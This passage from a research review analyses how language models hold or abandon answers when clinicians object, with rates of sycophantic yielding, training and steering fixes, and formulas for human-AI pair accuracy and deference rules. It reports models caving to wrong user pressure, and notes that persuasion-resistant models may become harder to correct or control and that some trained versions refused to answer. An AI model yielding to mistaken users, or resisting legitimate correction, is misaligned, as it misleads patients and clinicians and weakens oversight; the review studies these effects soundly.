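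The filter also removes some helpful next steps. When the notes came from an expert, it kept 73.1% of them on average and removed 20.5% that the models had included in at least one run. A vote on the final diagnosis would have a similar effect on k and c. If a model drops the right diagnosis in a minority of runs on a case, the vote usually keeps it, but if the model drops it in most runs, the vote makes the loss nearly certain. The same is true of corrections, so voting helps only where the model is already right in most runs.

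Many models let the deployer choose how much they reason. For GPT-5, more reasoning reduced the damage done by misleading notes from 10.4 points to between 1.7 and 4.4. It also sharply cut both k and c when a clinician disagreed openly, as the GPT-5 rates given earlier show. Sonnet 4.5 showed no consistent pattern. A hospital therefore can't assume that more reasoning will make its own model firmer, and if the model does become firmer, the hospital needs to check how c has changed.

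Another option is to have one model talk to the user and another make the diagnosis. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated biased patients, who had settled on a wrong diagnosis and stressed whatever seemed to support it. Six models each talked to the patients for three rounds and then answered an exam question about the case. Their accuracy was 7 to 39 points lower with biased patients than with neutral ones. When o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, answered from the transcripts instead, accuracy with biased patients rose by about 10 to 39 points on five of the models' transcripts and fell by one point on GPT-4o's.

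Much of that gain came from using a better diagnostician, since o1-mini also raised accuracy with neutral patients. Splitting the roles between two models didn't always make the system less sensitive to bias. When GPT-4o talked to the patient and o1-mini made the diagnosis, biased patients lowered accuracy by 12.4 points, compared with 8.5 when GPT-4o did both. When o1-mini did both, they lowered it by only 2.1 points, to 85.1%, which was better than any of the split systems. The transcripts contained the patient's slanted account and the first model's responses to it, so the diagnosing model was never truly independent. Passing on the facts without the opinions might work better, but the study didn't test this.

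It also did not measure c, because the biased patients were always wrong. A diagnosing model that never talks to the user can't give in to her repeated objections, but she can correct it only if someone passes on her new information.

### What a developer can do

Developers can train a model to keep its correct answers, but, as noted earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI also want people to be able to correct and instruct their models. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) warn in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* that resistance to persuasion could make a model harder to control. Developers who train a model to keep its correct answers should therefore check separately that it still carries out decisions it disagrees with.

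To reduce yielding, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia propose correcting the reward by subtracting a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a user who is known to be wrong. They derive the penalty mathematically but don't train a model with it. In the example above, a penalty of one point would bring the rate of agreement back from 40% to 20%. Because the penalty applies only when the user is wrong, it should in theory not change c. In practice, it needs a detector that can reliably tell agreement from politeness, and the model might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

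Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did train models, using examples of both resisting and accepting persuasion. They had two small models debate trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn. They scored each reply on whether its own answer and the later answers in the conversation were right. They then trained the models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, balancing the two kinds of examples. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B, averaged over three training runs. The test supplied the earlier conversation, so the rates are close to k and c but not identical.

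| Training | Fails to keep a right answer (approximately k) | Accepts a correction (approximately c) |
|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 45.5% | 61.5% |
| Accepting only | 58.3% | 66.2% |
| Resisting only | 49.3% | 13.7% |
| Both | 19.6% | 68.7% |

Training only to resist nearly eliminated the larger model's ability to accept correction. On average, it also didn't help the model keep right answers, probably because some of the trained versions refused to answer at all. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B kept more right answers after this training, but its rate of accepting correction (c) fell from 59% to 19%. Training the larger model both to keep right answers and to accept correction improved both rates.

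The probabilities that the smaller trained model assigned to its own answer and to the alternative were enough to predict about 96% of its decisions on whether to switch. Such a model does well as long as it gives the right answer the higher probability, but it will keep a wrong answer it is confident about. The debates were also between models, about trivia, so the training may not carry over to discussions with a physician about a patient's notes.

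Later results are less encouraging. Ma and colleagues trained four small models on four question sets and measured c, the rate at which a model corrected itself after seeing a reference note. Training Llama-3.1-8B only to withstand pressure reduced k by 32.9 points on one set, but also reduced c by about 50 points. Training for both aims improved both rates in nine of the 16 combinations of model and question set. This joint training worked worst on Qwen3-8B, which had yielded only 17.1% of the time on average before training. Training that model only to resist pressure raised its k on all four sets, so further training may harm a model that is already fairly firm.

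Steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers. Lee compared these numbers in cases where Qwen3-4B kept a right answer and cases where it dropped one, then added the difference to the numbers it produced in later conversations. The model answered without reasoning in this test. At one strength, steering eliminated yielding (k fell from 6.1% to 0%), but it also eliminated nearly all correction (c fell from 13.8% to 1.5%), and accuracy didn't change.

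In Aamir and Bin Adil's later study, removing a similar pattern from Qwen2.5-7B reduced switches to wrong answers by 4.8 points, about a quarter of the total. The same procedure had no detectable effect on Llama-3.1-8B. Ma and colleagues tried to separate the pattern for yielding to pressure from the one for responding to evidence before steering with them. With this change, 10 of 36 settings improved responses to evidence without increasing yielding, up from 5, but the gains were small and varied by model.

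### Does firmness have to cost openness?

The steering results and GPT-5's diagnoses suggest that a model can hold its right answers only by refusing more corrections. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found the same pattern when comparing two Claude models. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion was attributed to a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert, the figures were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions corrected the models' own mistakes, so Opus must have rejected many useful corrections, even though its lower rates make it look much better.

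The team also looked for a shared mechanism inside smaller models. They identified the 1,000 weights that contributed most to yielding in Llama-3.1-8B, about one in every ten million, and set them to zero. The model then yielded less to users, but it also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Its general abilities hardly changed, so the loss wasn't simply due to overall damage to the model.

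Lee argues that the conflict between keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones comes partly from cutting models off before they have finished reasoning. To test this, Lee trained a classifier on a model's internal activity to predict which wrong answers the model would correct, then used it to predict which right answers the same model would drop. The classifier improved on predictions from the model's confidence alone when replies were short, as one would expect if a single tendency to change answers lay behind both kinds of change, but not when the model replied in full.

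The signal detection measures from earlier help reconcile these findings, because steering seems mainly to change bias, while some other interventions improve discrimination between good and bad objections. Longer replies raised Qwen3-4B's discrimination on MMLU from about 0.2 to 0.9, and training on both kinds of persuasion raised Llama-3.1-70B's from about 0.4 to 1.3. These gains show that the trade-off can be avoided. But more reasoning slightly lowered GPT-5's discrimination, so reasoning isn't enough by itself.

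Differences between the tests may explain why reasoning helped one model more than the other. Qwen3-4B gave its first answer without reasoning, so a long reply was its first chance to think the question through, and it might have corrected many of the same mistakes without a challenge. GPT-5 had already reasoned before it chose a diagnosis, so its remaining errors were ones that reasoning had not fixed. The user in Lee's experiment also offered no argument, so the model had to check its own work, while GPT-5 had to judge a clinician's case for a particular diagnosis.

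Reasoning could even make a model more likely to give in, if the model uses it to justify what the user has said. Christophe and colleagues report that this happened in the "Thinking" versions of Qwen3, which they say were especially vulnerable to a self-described expert. But their detailed results don't support the claim, because they give identical figures for the expert's suggestion and an ordinary one in these models. In those results, the smallest Thinking model yielded more than its non-Thinking counterpart, while the two larger ones yielded slightly less.

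Opus 4.5 provides better evidence. When a clinician argued for a wrong diagnosis, the model abandoned its correct one 33.9% of the time without extended reasoning and about 43% with it. In the negotiation tests, Opus 5.5 also gave in more often at high effort. Neither result shows that reasoning caused the yielding, but both are good reasons to test every reasoning setting before using it.

Some researchers are trying to make models respond differently to pressure and evidence within the same message. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) describes a method that uses the model's own judgement to identify which words only apply pressure and which carry information. It then reduces the influence of the pressuring words and increases that of the informative ones. The method depends on the model sorting the words correctly.

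Lee found a similar limit when steering Qwen3-4B only where a classifier predicted that the model's answer was right. A perfect classifier would have raised accuracy by 6.9 points, but the best real one raised it by 0.4.

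## Calculating the accuracy of the pair

The value of a firmer AI depends on what people do with the answers it sticks to. The three shares of cases (B, A and H) and the four rates (h, f, k and c) are enough to estimate roughly how often the pair ends up right. The formula below is new and deliberately simple, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It extends Berger and colleagues' formula for people who receive fixed advice, by letting the AI change its answer when the person objects.

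### The formula

When both parties are right at the start, nobody objects and the right answer stands. These cases contribute B.

When only the AI is right, the person objects. The AI keeps its answer with probability 1 − k, and the person then accepts it with probability h. The pair is correct only if both happen, so these cases contribute A(1 − k)h to its accuracy.

When only the person is right, the person objects again. The AI adopts the right answer with probability c. Otherwise it holds to its wrong answer, and the person accepts that with probability f. The pair loses f(1 − c) of these cases and keeps the rest, which contribute H[1 − f(1 − c)]. Adding the three gives:

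accuracy = B + A(1 − k)h + H[1 − f(1 − c)]

The formula assumes that the person voices every disagreement and that the person's answer stands if the AI gives in. It also assumes that if both start out wrong, their final answer is wrong, and that neither abandons an answer they agreed on.

The first assumption is easy to relax. If people object in only a share v of disagreements, vk and vc replace k and c. In *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (Sheffer, Miron and colleagues, 2025), medical students chose which exam questions to discuss with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. The published percentages imply that the students discussed roughly two thirds of the questions on which they and the model first disagreed. At that rate, any difference in accuracy between a firm AI and a yielding one shrinks by about a third.

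Strictly, h and f should describe what people do after the AI has heard their objection and kept its answer. Experiments with recorded advice measure something slightly different, because an AI that explains why an objection fails may persuade people more than a fixed answer does, or may irritate them more.

### A worked example

Take 100 cases with the shares from the ten pooled datasets: B = 56, A = 21, H = 13, and 10 in which neither party is right. The person alone scores 69 and the AI alone 77. A perfect judge of who was right would score 90. People accept advice at the pooled rates, h = 0.34 and f = 0.20. For the AI, take the two settings of GPT-5 that Lopez and colleagues tested: a yielding one without reasoning (k = 0.457, c = 0.864) and a firm one with it (k = 0.062, c = 0.263). Then:

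yielding AI: 56 + (21 × 0.543 × 0.34) + 13 × (1 − 0.20 × 0.136) = 56 + 3.9 + 12.6 = 72.5

firm AI: 56 + (21 × 0.938 × 0.34) + 13 × (1 − 0.20 × 0.737) = 56 + 6.7 + 11.1 = 73.8

The table adds two kinds of people who are more receptive to advice. The values 0.71 and 0.53 are the rates at which a second person in the same datasets agreed with the AI without seeing its answer. The middle row is an optimistic case in which people accept far more correct advice without accepting more wrong advice.

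| People's acceptance rates | Yielding AI | Firm AI | Gain from firmness |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.34, f = 0.20 | 72.5 | 73.8 | 1.3 |
| h = 0.71, f = 0.20 | 76.7 | 81.1 | 4.3 |
| h = 0.71, f = 0.53 | 76.2 | 77.9 | 1.7 |

(The gains come from unrounded figures.) The inputs describe different people, tasks and AIs, so the results illustrate how the parts interact but don't predict how any real pair would do.

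Firmness helps little when people reject the answer anyway. The firm AI keeps about eight correct answers that the yielding one would have dropped, but at h = 0.34 people accept fewer than three of them. Receptiveness also helps less when the AI has already given way. Raising h to 0.71 while f stays at 0.20 adds 7.3 points with the firm AI but only 4.2 with the yielding one. Making both changes together adds 3.1 points more than the sum of their separate effects. This extra gain equals A × (fall in k) × (rise in h). Much of this gain disappears if people also become more willing to accept wrong advice, which lowers the firm pair's accuracy from 81.1 to 77.9.

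At h = 0.34, neither pair matches the AI alone, which scores 77. Even if the AI never dropped a right answer and accepted every correction, the pair would reach only 76.1. People would have to accept more than 8/21, or 38%, of such an AI's correct advice for the pair to beat 77.

In general, the pair beats the AI when the person overrides it in more cases that only the person had right than cases that only the AI had right. Campagner and colleagues proved a condition of this kind and checked it in seven clinical studies. In four of them, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and the pair failed to beat it. Doctors in all four overrode the AI wrongly more often than rightly. In a study of possible bleeding in the gut, for example, they did so wrongly 649 times and rightly 410 times.

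Live conversations offer a partial check on the table. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, both alone and with GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Some people answered each question before discussing it with the AI, and in 1,395 of those cases only the person or only the AI was right. The share of final answers that were right when only the AI was right, plus the same share when only the person was right, comes to 1.47. A pair that could not tell who was right would score 1.

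In the formula, the same sum is (1 − k)h + 1 − f(1 − c). With the firm AI, it comes to 1.17, 1.52 and 1.28 in the three rows of the table. The sum for people in live conversation was 1.47, so they did much better than the top row would suggest. That figure is approximate, because the researchers judged whether the AI was right from separate runs on the same question, not from what it told each person. It also combines the effects of the AI wrongly yielding and people wrongly overriding it.

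### When a firmer AI helps

Making an AI firmer usually lowers both k and c. The fall in k saves A × h × (fall in k) cases, and the fall in c costs H × f × (fall in c). A firmer AI therefore helps if:

A × h × (fall in k) > H × f × (fall in c)

In the top row of the table, the left side is 21 × 0.34 × 0.395 = 2.8 and the right side is 13 × 0.20 × 0.601 = 1.6. The gain is 1.3 points rather than 1.2 because it is calculated from the unrounded values.

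Moving from the yielding setting to the firm one can raise accuracy far more in other cases. With the values from the Seoul study of middle-ear images (A = 34, H = 3, h = 0.85 and f = 0.30), it would raise the pair's accuracy by about 11 points.

When the person is more accurate than the AI, a firm AI can make the pair less accurate. One study that Campagner and colleagues examined asked endoscopists to rate how active ulcerative colitis was in 30 cases, with advice from a simulated AI. The doctors were right in 82.6% of their first ratings and the AI in 80.0%. Only the AI was right in 12.0% of decisions, and only the doctor in 14.6%. The counts give acceptance rates of h = 0.335 and f = 0.222. If the AI had been able to respond to objections, switching it from yielding to firm would have gained about 1.6 correct decisions per 100 and lost about 2.0, lowering the pair's accuracy from 84.4%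 to 84.0%. The loss is small because these doctors rejected most advice. At acceptance rates of 0.71 and 0.53, it would be 1.3 points.

A more accurate AI doesn't guarantee that firmness will help much, either. If people in the worked example accepted every answer the AI held to, right or wrong, firmness would save 8.3 cases and lose 7.8, even though the AI is eight points more accurate than the people. Firmness helps most when people can tell right answers from wrong ones.

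### When more receptive people help

Training or a new interface that makes people accept more advice is likely to raise both h and f. The rise in h only matters where the AI has kept a right answer, and the rise in f only where it has kept a wrong one. More receptive people therefore help if:

A(1 − k) × (rise in h) > H(1 − c) × (rise in f)

With the firm AI, moving from the top row of the table to the bottom row gains 21 × 0.938 × 0.37 = 7.3 and loses 13 × 0.737 × 0.33 = 3.2.

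The test also limits how much over-reliance a hospital can tolerate. With the firm AI, a rise in h improves the pair's accuracy as long as f rises by less than about twice as much. With the yielding AI, f could rise more than six times as much as h, because that AI accepts most corrections and leaves few wrong answers for people to follow. For the colitis doctors with the firm AI, the limit is about one to one, so an intervention that raised both rates equally would barely change their accuracy.

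### Cases that are hard for both

Calculating B, A and H from the two parties' separate accuracies alone requires assuming that their errors are unrelated, which can make the pair's score too high. If a person is right 69% of the time and an AI is right 77% of the time, this assumption means both would be right in 53.1 cases out of 100, only the AI in 23.9 and only the person in 15.9. The firm pair in the middle row would then score 82.6, which is 1.5 points too high.

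Errors are rarely unrelated. Riedl and Weidmann found that questions harder for people were also harder for both AIs. If individual accuracies stayed the same but both parties were wrong in 20 cases instead of 10, only the AI would be right in 11 cases and only the person in 3. With the same four rates, the pair would score 75.9, below the AI alone. As in the model of Amin and colleagues, the benefit depends on what the AI adds to the person's knowledge, so an evaluator should count the shares directly instead of deriving them from the two accuracies.

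Difficulty also affects the rates within each group. The term A(1 − k)h multiplies two averages, which is correct only if the AI's yielding and the person's rejection are unrelated across cases. Some hard cases are misleading, like the torn aorta that resembles a heart attack. Lopez and colleagues found that 20 of 21 model variants gave up the right diagnosis more often when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis than for a weak one. A physician is probably also slower to abandon a plausible diagnosis.

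Suppose that in half of the 21 cases where only the AI is right, the wrong answer is misleading, so the yielding AI gives way 20 percentage points more often than its average and people accept its answer 20 points less often. Suppose the reverse is true in the other half. The averages are still k = 0.457 and h = 0.71, but the pair scores 77.6 instead of 76.7, because the two failures often occur in the same case and the pair can lose each case only once. Stopping the AI from yielding would save only 6.0 cases, instead of the 6.8 that the formula predicts, because people would reject many of the correct answers it kept.

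Other hard cases are obscure and leave both the person and the AI unsure. Sheffer and colleagues found that people and models both changed their answers more often when they were unsure. In disagreements, the more accurate partner, usually the model, adopted the other's answer 47.7% of the time when its confidence was low and 8.9% when it was high. On such cases, the AI gives in more often, but people also accept its answers more often. If half of the 21 cases were like this, with the same 20-point differences, the pair would score 75.9, and stopping the AI from giving in would save 7.7 cases. Measuring k and h on the same cases, and multiplying them within groups of similar cases before averaging, avoids both mistakes.

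### When the AI changes how people behave

The formula assumes that h and f stay the same whatever the AI does. But an AI that gives in to a mistaken person may make her more confident. The formula counts the case as wrong with or without that added confidence, because her answer already stands, but the reassurance could stop her from checking it.

Suppose people order a decisive test 20% of the time when they still disagree with the AI, and never when it agrees with them. With h = 0.34, the firm AI leaves 13.0 cases in which it is right and the person has rejected its answer. Tests correct 2.6 of these, which raises the pair's accuracy to 76.4%. The yielding AI leaves 7.5 such cases, so testing raises its pair's accuracy only to 74.0%. The benefit of firmness therefore grows from 1.3 points to 2.4.

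Reassurance from the AI could also affect later cases. If repeated agreement made people 10 percentage points less likely to accept correct advice, the yielding pair's accuracy would fall from 72.5 to 71.4 percent.

There is little direct evidence on the size of these effects. Lopez and colleagues did not measure how the models' replies affected clinicians. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people discussed questions with two language-model judges. In the less accurate group, average confidence rose from 60.5 to 73.2 over the whole exchange, while accuracy rose from 33.3% to 41.7%. This shows that confidence can grow in a group that is still mostly wrong, but it doesn't isolate the effect of an AI giving way, because the models seldom agreed with each other.

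People may also respond to a better AI by trusting it more. If the rates stay fixed, an AI that corrects some of its mistakes and makes no new ones can't lower the formula's result. But *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a more capable AI can make the team less accurate, depending on how much its evidence overlaps with the person's and how the person combines the two. Suppose the AI in the worked example corrects its answers in two of the cases that only the person had been getting right, which raises its accuracy from 77 to 79. If people respond by accepting wrong advice twice as often (f = 0.40) and correct advice no more often, the firm pair's accuracy falls from 73.8 to 72.5.

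A more accurate AI does not necessarily make people more likely to accept its mistakes. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that when the AI was wrong, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one about 10% of the time with GPT-4o and 13% of the time with Llama, which was much less accurate.

### Cases in which both start wrong

Sometimes two wrong answers lead to a right one. If r is the share of both-wrong cases that the pair rescues, and l is the share of both-right cases that it spoils, the formula needs another term:

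change in accuracy = (neither right × r) − (B × l)

Campagner and colleagues publish enough counts to estimate both rates. Across their seven studies, doctors ended with the right answer in 316 of the 2,701 cases in which they and the AI had both been wrong (11.7%), and with a wrong answer in 278 of the 17,493 in which both had been right (1.6%). In the worked example, the first rate would add 1.2 points to the pair's accuracy and the second would remove 0.9, so ignoring them does little harm. The doctors also couldn't discuss the cases with the AI, because its advice was fixed. Most of the changes from wrong to right come from a study of bowel lesions. According to Berger and colleagues, doctors in that study gave their two answers at least two weeks apart, so many of these changes may simply reflect a second look.

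Discussion may help a pair do better than always deferring to whichever party is likelier to be right on a given question. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that, on questions the person and the AI would each probably have got wrong alone, pairs in conversation scored 4.6 points higher than they would have by deferring this way, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.9 to 8.1 points. They found no such benefit when they reanalysed an earlier experiment in which the AI gave one-way advice. On all 23 questions that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people working alone.

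The 4.6 points can't be used as r, because a person who will probably be wrong is still sometimes right. But even a small r matters. With ten both-wrong cases per hundred, every 10 percentage points of r add one point of accuracy. If an AI that readily reconsiders helped the pair get three of the ten right and a firm one helped with only one, the yielding pair in the top row would score 75.5 and the firm pair 74.8, reversing their order.

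Conversation can also lead the pair to a wrong answer when the person and the AI would each have been right alone. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that this happened on 5.6% of questions with GPT-4o, accounting for more than half of the total harm from working with it. The estimate comes from a fitted statistical model rather than observed changes of mind, but a loss of that size would outweigh most of the gains in the table. Evaluators of conversational systems should therefore record what happens to all four groups of cases, including those where the person and the AI agreed from the start.

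## Deciding who should defer to whom

When a person and an AI still disagree, they need a rule for choosing between their answers. The decision can always go to the person, always go to the AI, or go to whichever is more confident. Alternatively, a trained selector can assign each case to one of them, or a third party can break the tie. If the AI records its answer before anyone objects, any of these rules can use that answer, so the result can't be affected if the AI later gives in to a mistaken person.

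The rules differ only in how they settle disputes, so one formula can compare them:

accuracy = B + A × (share of AI-only-right cases that go to the AI) + H × (share of human-only-right cases that go to the person)

In the worked example from the ten pooled datasets (B = 56, A = 21, H = 13), the AI alone scores 77 and the person alone scores 69. At the pooled rates, a person who sees the AI's answer before deciding accepts correct advice 34% of the time and rejects wrong advice 80% of the time. That person scores 56 + (21 × 0.34) + (13 × 0.80) = 73.5, compared with 73 for settling every disagreement by coin toss.

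### When one party should always decide

The AI should have the final say when it is far more accurate than the people available and they can rarely correct its mistakes. In the Seoul middle-ear study, the formula gives an accuracy of about 92% if the clinicians have the final say, compared with 95% for the AI alone. The clinicians were right and the AI wrong in about 3% of readings, so even a perfect selector could add very little to the AI's accuracy.

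*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with a smaller accuracy gap between the AI and people. On 952 test questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and a vote of lay raters 49.9%. The best rule for choosing between their answers reached 69.3%, and the rules tested chose the AI's answer on 93–99% of questions. The study was too small to distinguish the 0.4-point gain from chance. Experts might have added more, since some questions were at graduate level.

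The person should make the decision if she is more accurate than the AI, often has information it lacks, or is good at judging its advice. For the colitis doctors described earlier, who were slightly more accurate than their AI, the formula gives 83.4% accuracy if they decide after seeing the AI's advice, compared with 82.6% on their own. The expert quiz players in *AI, Take the Wheel* were also good at judging advice. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to use a correct suggestion and relied too much on misleading ones in 1.7%.

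Some workplaces also let the person choose which cases to hand over to the AI. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people who were more confident in themselves delegated less, even after controlling for how accurate they thought the AI was. This is sensible only if the confident people are also usually right.

### Letting the more confident party decide

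A confidence rule settles each dispute in favor of whichever party is more confident. Their confidence levels are comparable only if both parties are calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches their accuracy. A calibrated party is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. If the AI is overconfident, the rule would sometimes favor its answer when the person is more likely to be right.

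Calibration alone isn't enough for the rule to work. Each party must also be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, an ability that Li and Steyvers (2025) call metacognitive sensitivity in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*. An AI that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. The usual measure of metacognitive sensitivity, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

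Suppose a physician is right in 70 of 100 cases and is always 70% confident. She can work with either of two calibrated AIs:

- The steady AI is right in 80 cases and always reports 80% confidence. It wins every dispute, so the pair scores 80.
- The discerning AI is right in only 75. It reports 95% confidence in 60 cases, of which it gets 57 right, and 45% confidence in the other 40, of which it gets 18 right. The rule gives those 40 to the physician, who gets 28 right, so the pair scores 57 + 28 = 85.

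The discerning AI is less accurate than the steady one but makes the better partner, because it shows the physician when to ignore it. This assumes she is as accurate as usual on the 40 cases that are hard for that AI. If she got only half of them right, the pair would score 77, which is higher than the discerning AI alone but lower than she would score by following the steady one.

Li and Steyvers derived a general version of this result and checked it on images that 145 people and 20 versions of five image classifiers had labelled separately. Their program paired each person with each classifier and took the answer from whichever had been more accurate at that level of confidence. Pairs did better when either party's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly. Some less accurate people therefore made better partners than more accurate ones. If the person was much less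 accurate than the AI, the AI's accuracy mattered most.

In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues argued that people may gain more from an AI whose performance they can predict, even if it is slightly less accurate. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) later found that, in simulated decisions, teams that switched between specialist models beat teams with a standard model, even though the standard model was more accurate on its own than the specialists.

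A weaker partner can also help by making different mistakes. In the 3,957-item study by Shi and colleagues, the votes of three people were about as accurate on the test questions as Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model. But people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. A selector that always chose the correct answer when either partner had it would have scored 79.1% with Sonnet and people, and 74.9% with Sonnet and Gemini. Anyone considering a second AI to settle disputes should first check how often the two AIs make the same mistakes.

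### Why selectors have gained so little

Shi and colleagues tested whether real selectors could achieve any of this gain. One rule chose the more confident party. Another chose the people whenever the AI's confidence fell below a cut-off. A third used both parties' confidence to predict whether each was right, then chose the one more likely to be right. They tested these rules in 260 configurations, varying the model, the measure of confidence and the kind of help given to the human raters.

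For each configuration, they took the rule that did best on the test questions, which inflates the results because nobody could have known that rule in advance. Even so, the chosen rules scored on average 0.3 points below whichever of the people or the AI was more accurate on each dataset. A perfect selector would have beaten Sonnet by 12.7 points across all items.

Whether deferring to the more confident party appears to help depends on the comparison. Across all the test questions, this rule raised accuracy from Sonnet's 67.0% to 67.9%, a small but statistically clear gain. But on the robot-safety questions, it scored 79.3%, while people alone scored 84.7%. A hospital that compared the rule only with its AI would see an improvement of one point and miss a loss of more than five.

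The confidence scores were only moderately informative. AUROC was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's, and 0.64 for agreement among the human raters. Rescaling the scores improved calibration overall but didn't necessarily make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. An evaluator who finds that answers given with 95% confidence are right 80% of the time can relabel them as 80%, but the wrong answers among them will still have the same score as the right ones.

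A deference rule matters only when the parties disagree, so even a useful overall score can mislead. In the quiz games, the AI's reported confidence barely helped to show who was right in a disagreement. Xu and colleagues found that confidence was no better than chance on tasks that involved detecting deception.

The other obstacle is that people and AI can find the same questions hard. Li and Steyvers's formula predicts that a partner as accurate as the human vote would add about six points to Sonnet's score, given an AUROC of 0.73. The formula assumes that people do equally well whether or not the AI is sure, which Xu and colleagues found was not the case. On the 122 test questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, while unaided people were right only 28.4% of the time. An AI's low confidence is therefore a reason to hand a case to a person only if that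 person is likely to do better.

Learned rules often chose the same party almost every time. With Gemini, the rule that predicted each party's correctness always chose the AI, so it missed all 418 test questions on which only the people were right. The cut-off rule chose people on only 54 of 3,163 questions. A language model that assigned each question by its content instead of the confidence scores didn't help either. It scored about a point below the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers added worked examples to its prompt, its choice of who should answer changed on 20 of 54 logic puzzles.

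Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, explain why a good selector is hard to build. If all mistakes are equally costly, the best possible rule gives a case to the person when:

chance that the person is right, given what the selector sees > chance that the AI's best answer is right, given the same information

The selector therefore needs information about where each party is more accurate, and the more expert the person, the more finely it has to divide the cases. If the physician knows about a scan that the system never received, the selector can't distinguish her case from others that look the same, so it can use only her average accuracy on such cases, which understates her accuracy on this one. Nalisnick and colleagues also cite a proof that, apart from trivial rules, no fixed way of combining two parties' calibrated confidence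 alone can guarantee a result at least as good as the weaker party's.

A selector is most promising where the person and the AI both have long records on the same kinds of case and differ in stable, visible ways. A hospital might find that its AI misreads images from one old scanner and send those images to a radiologist. Online platforms already do something similar when they let a model remove obviously prohibited posts and leave the ambiguous ones to people.

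### Letting a second person settle disputes

Berger and colleagues propose a rule that needs no confidence scores and no training data:

1. A person and the AI answer independently.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person answers without seeing the AI's advice, and that answer stands.

They call this the hybrid confirmation tree. For yes-or-no questions, let p be the accuracy of each person and m the accuracy of the AI. If all their errors are unrelated:

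accuracy = pm + p²(1 − m) + p(1 − p)m

people needed per case = 2 − [pm + (1 − p)(1 − m)]

The three terms of the accuracy formula cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where both people are right and the AI is wrong, and where the AI and the second person are right and the first person is wrong. With p = 0.69 and m = 0.77, as in the pooled datasets, the formulas give an accuracy of 80.6% and an average of 1.4 people per case.

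The real result was lower because people tend to get the same cases wrong as the AI. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of disputes where only the AI was right, but rejected the AI's wrong answer in just 47% of disputes where only the first person was right. At these rates, the rule scores 56 + (21 × 0.71) + (13 × 0.47) = 77.0.

The tie-breaker method still beat AI advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 points, although the smallest gain could easily be due to chance. The pooled estimate of the gain, from a statistical model of individual cases, was 4.45 points. The method did much better than advice when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, so it suits an AI that is right in most disputes.

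Berger and colleagues attribute the advantage to people's inability to tell good advice from bad and their reluctance to accept it. Judging by their figures, reluctance seems to matter more. By the signal detection measures used earlier, the tie-breakers' discrimination was 0.48, hardly better than the advised people's 0.43. But tie-breakers leaned towards the AI's answer (a bias of −0.31), while advised people leaned strongly against it (0.63). If the advised people had shared the tie-breakers' bias but judged advice no better than before, they would have scored 76.7, almost the same as the tie-breaker method. The method is useful in practice because nobody has to persuade a physician to abandon an answer she has already given.

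Compared with the AI alone, the method looks less impressive. Its score of 77.0 on the pooled rates merely equals the AI's 77. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, tested it on six datasets covering skin cancer, deepfakes, forecasting and rearrest, and the AI alone was more accurate in all six. If errors are unrelated, the accuracy formula implies that the method beats the AI only when:

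[p ÷ (1 − p)]² > m ÷ (1 − m)

People who are right 69% of the time could improve on an AI with an accuracy of up to about 83%. To improve on an AI that is right 95% of the time, they would have to be right more than 81% of the time. If errors are related, people would have to be right even more often.

The method also fails when people do little better than chance. People judging the hotel reviews were right only 51% of the time, so the second person was nearly guessing. In three of 16 comparisons, all on this task, the method did 1 to 6 points worse than AI advice with explanations or accuracy information.

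The second person should therefore be good at the task. In the five datasets with suitable records, when a top-third performer broke ties, the method beat AI advice by 5.6 to 17 points, depending on the first person's skill. With a bottom-third performer, it fell 1 to 3.3 points behind. A hospital could reserve its senior specialists for disputes and let junior staff give the first answers.

Because of disputes, the method needed a second person in 20% of cases for expert colonoscopists and 49% for hotel reviews. (The paper's main results give the lower figure as 22%, but its detailed table shows 20%.) Whether this adds work depends on current practice. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, so replacing one of them with an AI would save time. In the six-dataset study, the method needed 28–44% fewer human judgements than a majority vote of three people and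 was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate.

When one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the hospital can adjust the AI's cut-off for flagging cancer. If the AI flags cancer at the slightest suspicion, a case counts as clear only when two people clear it. If the AI rarely flags cancer, a case counts as positive only when two people see cancer.

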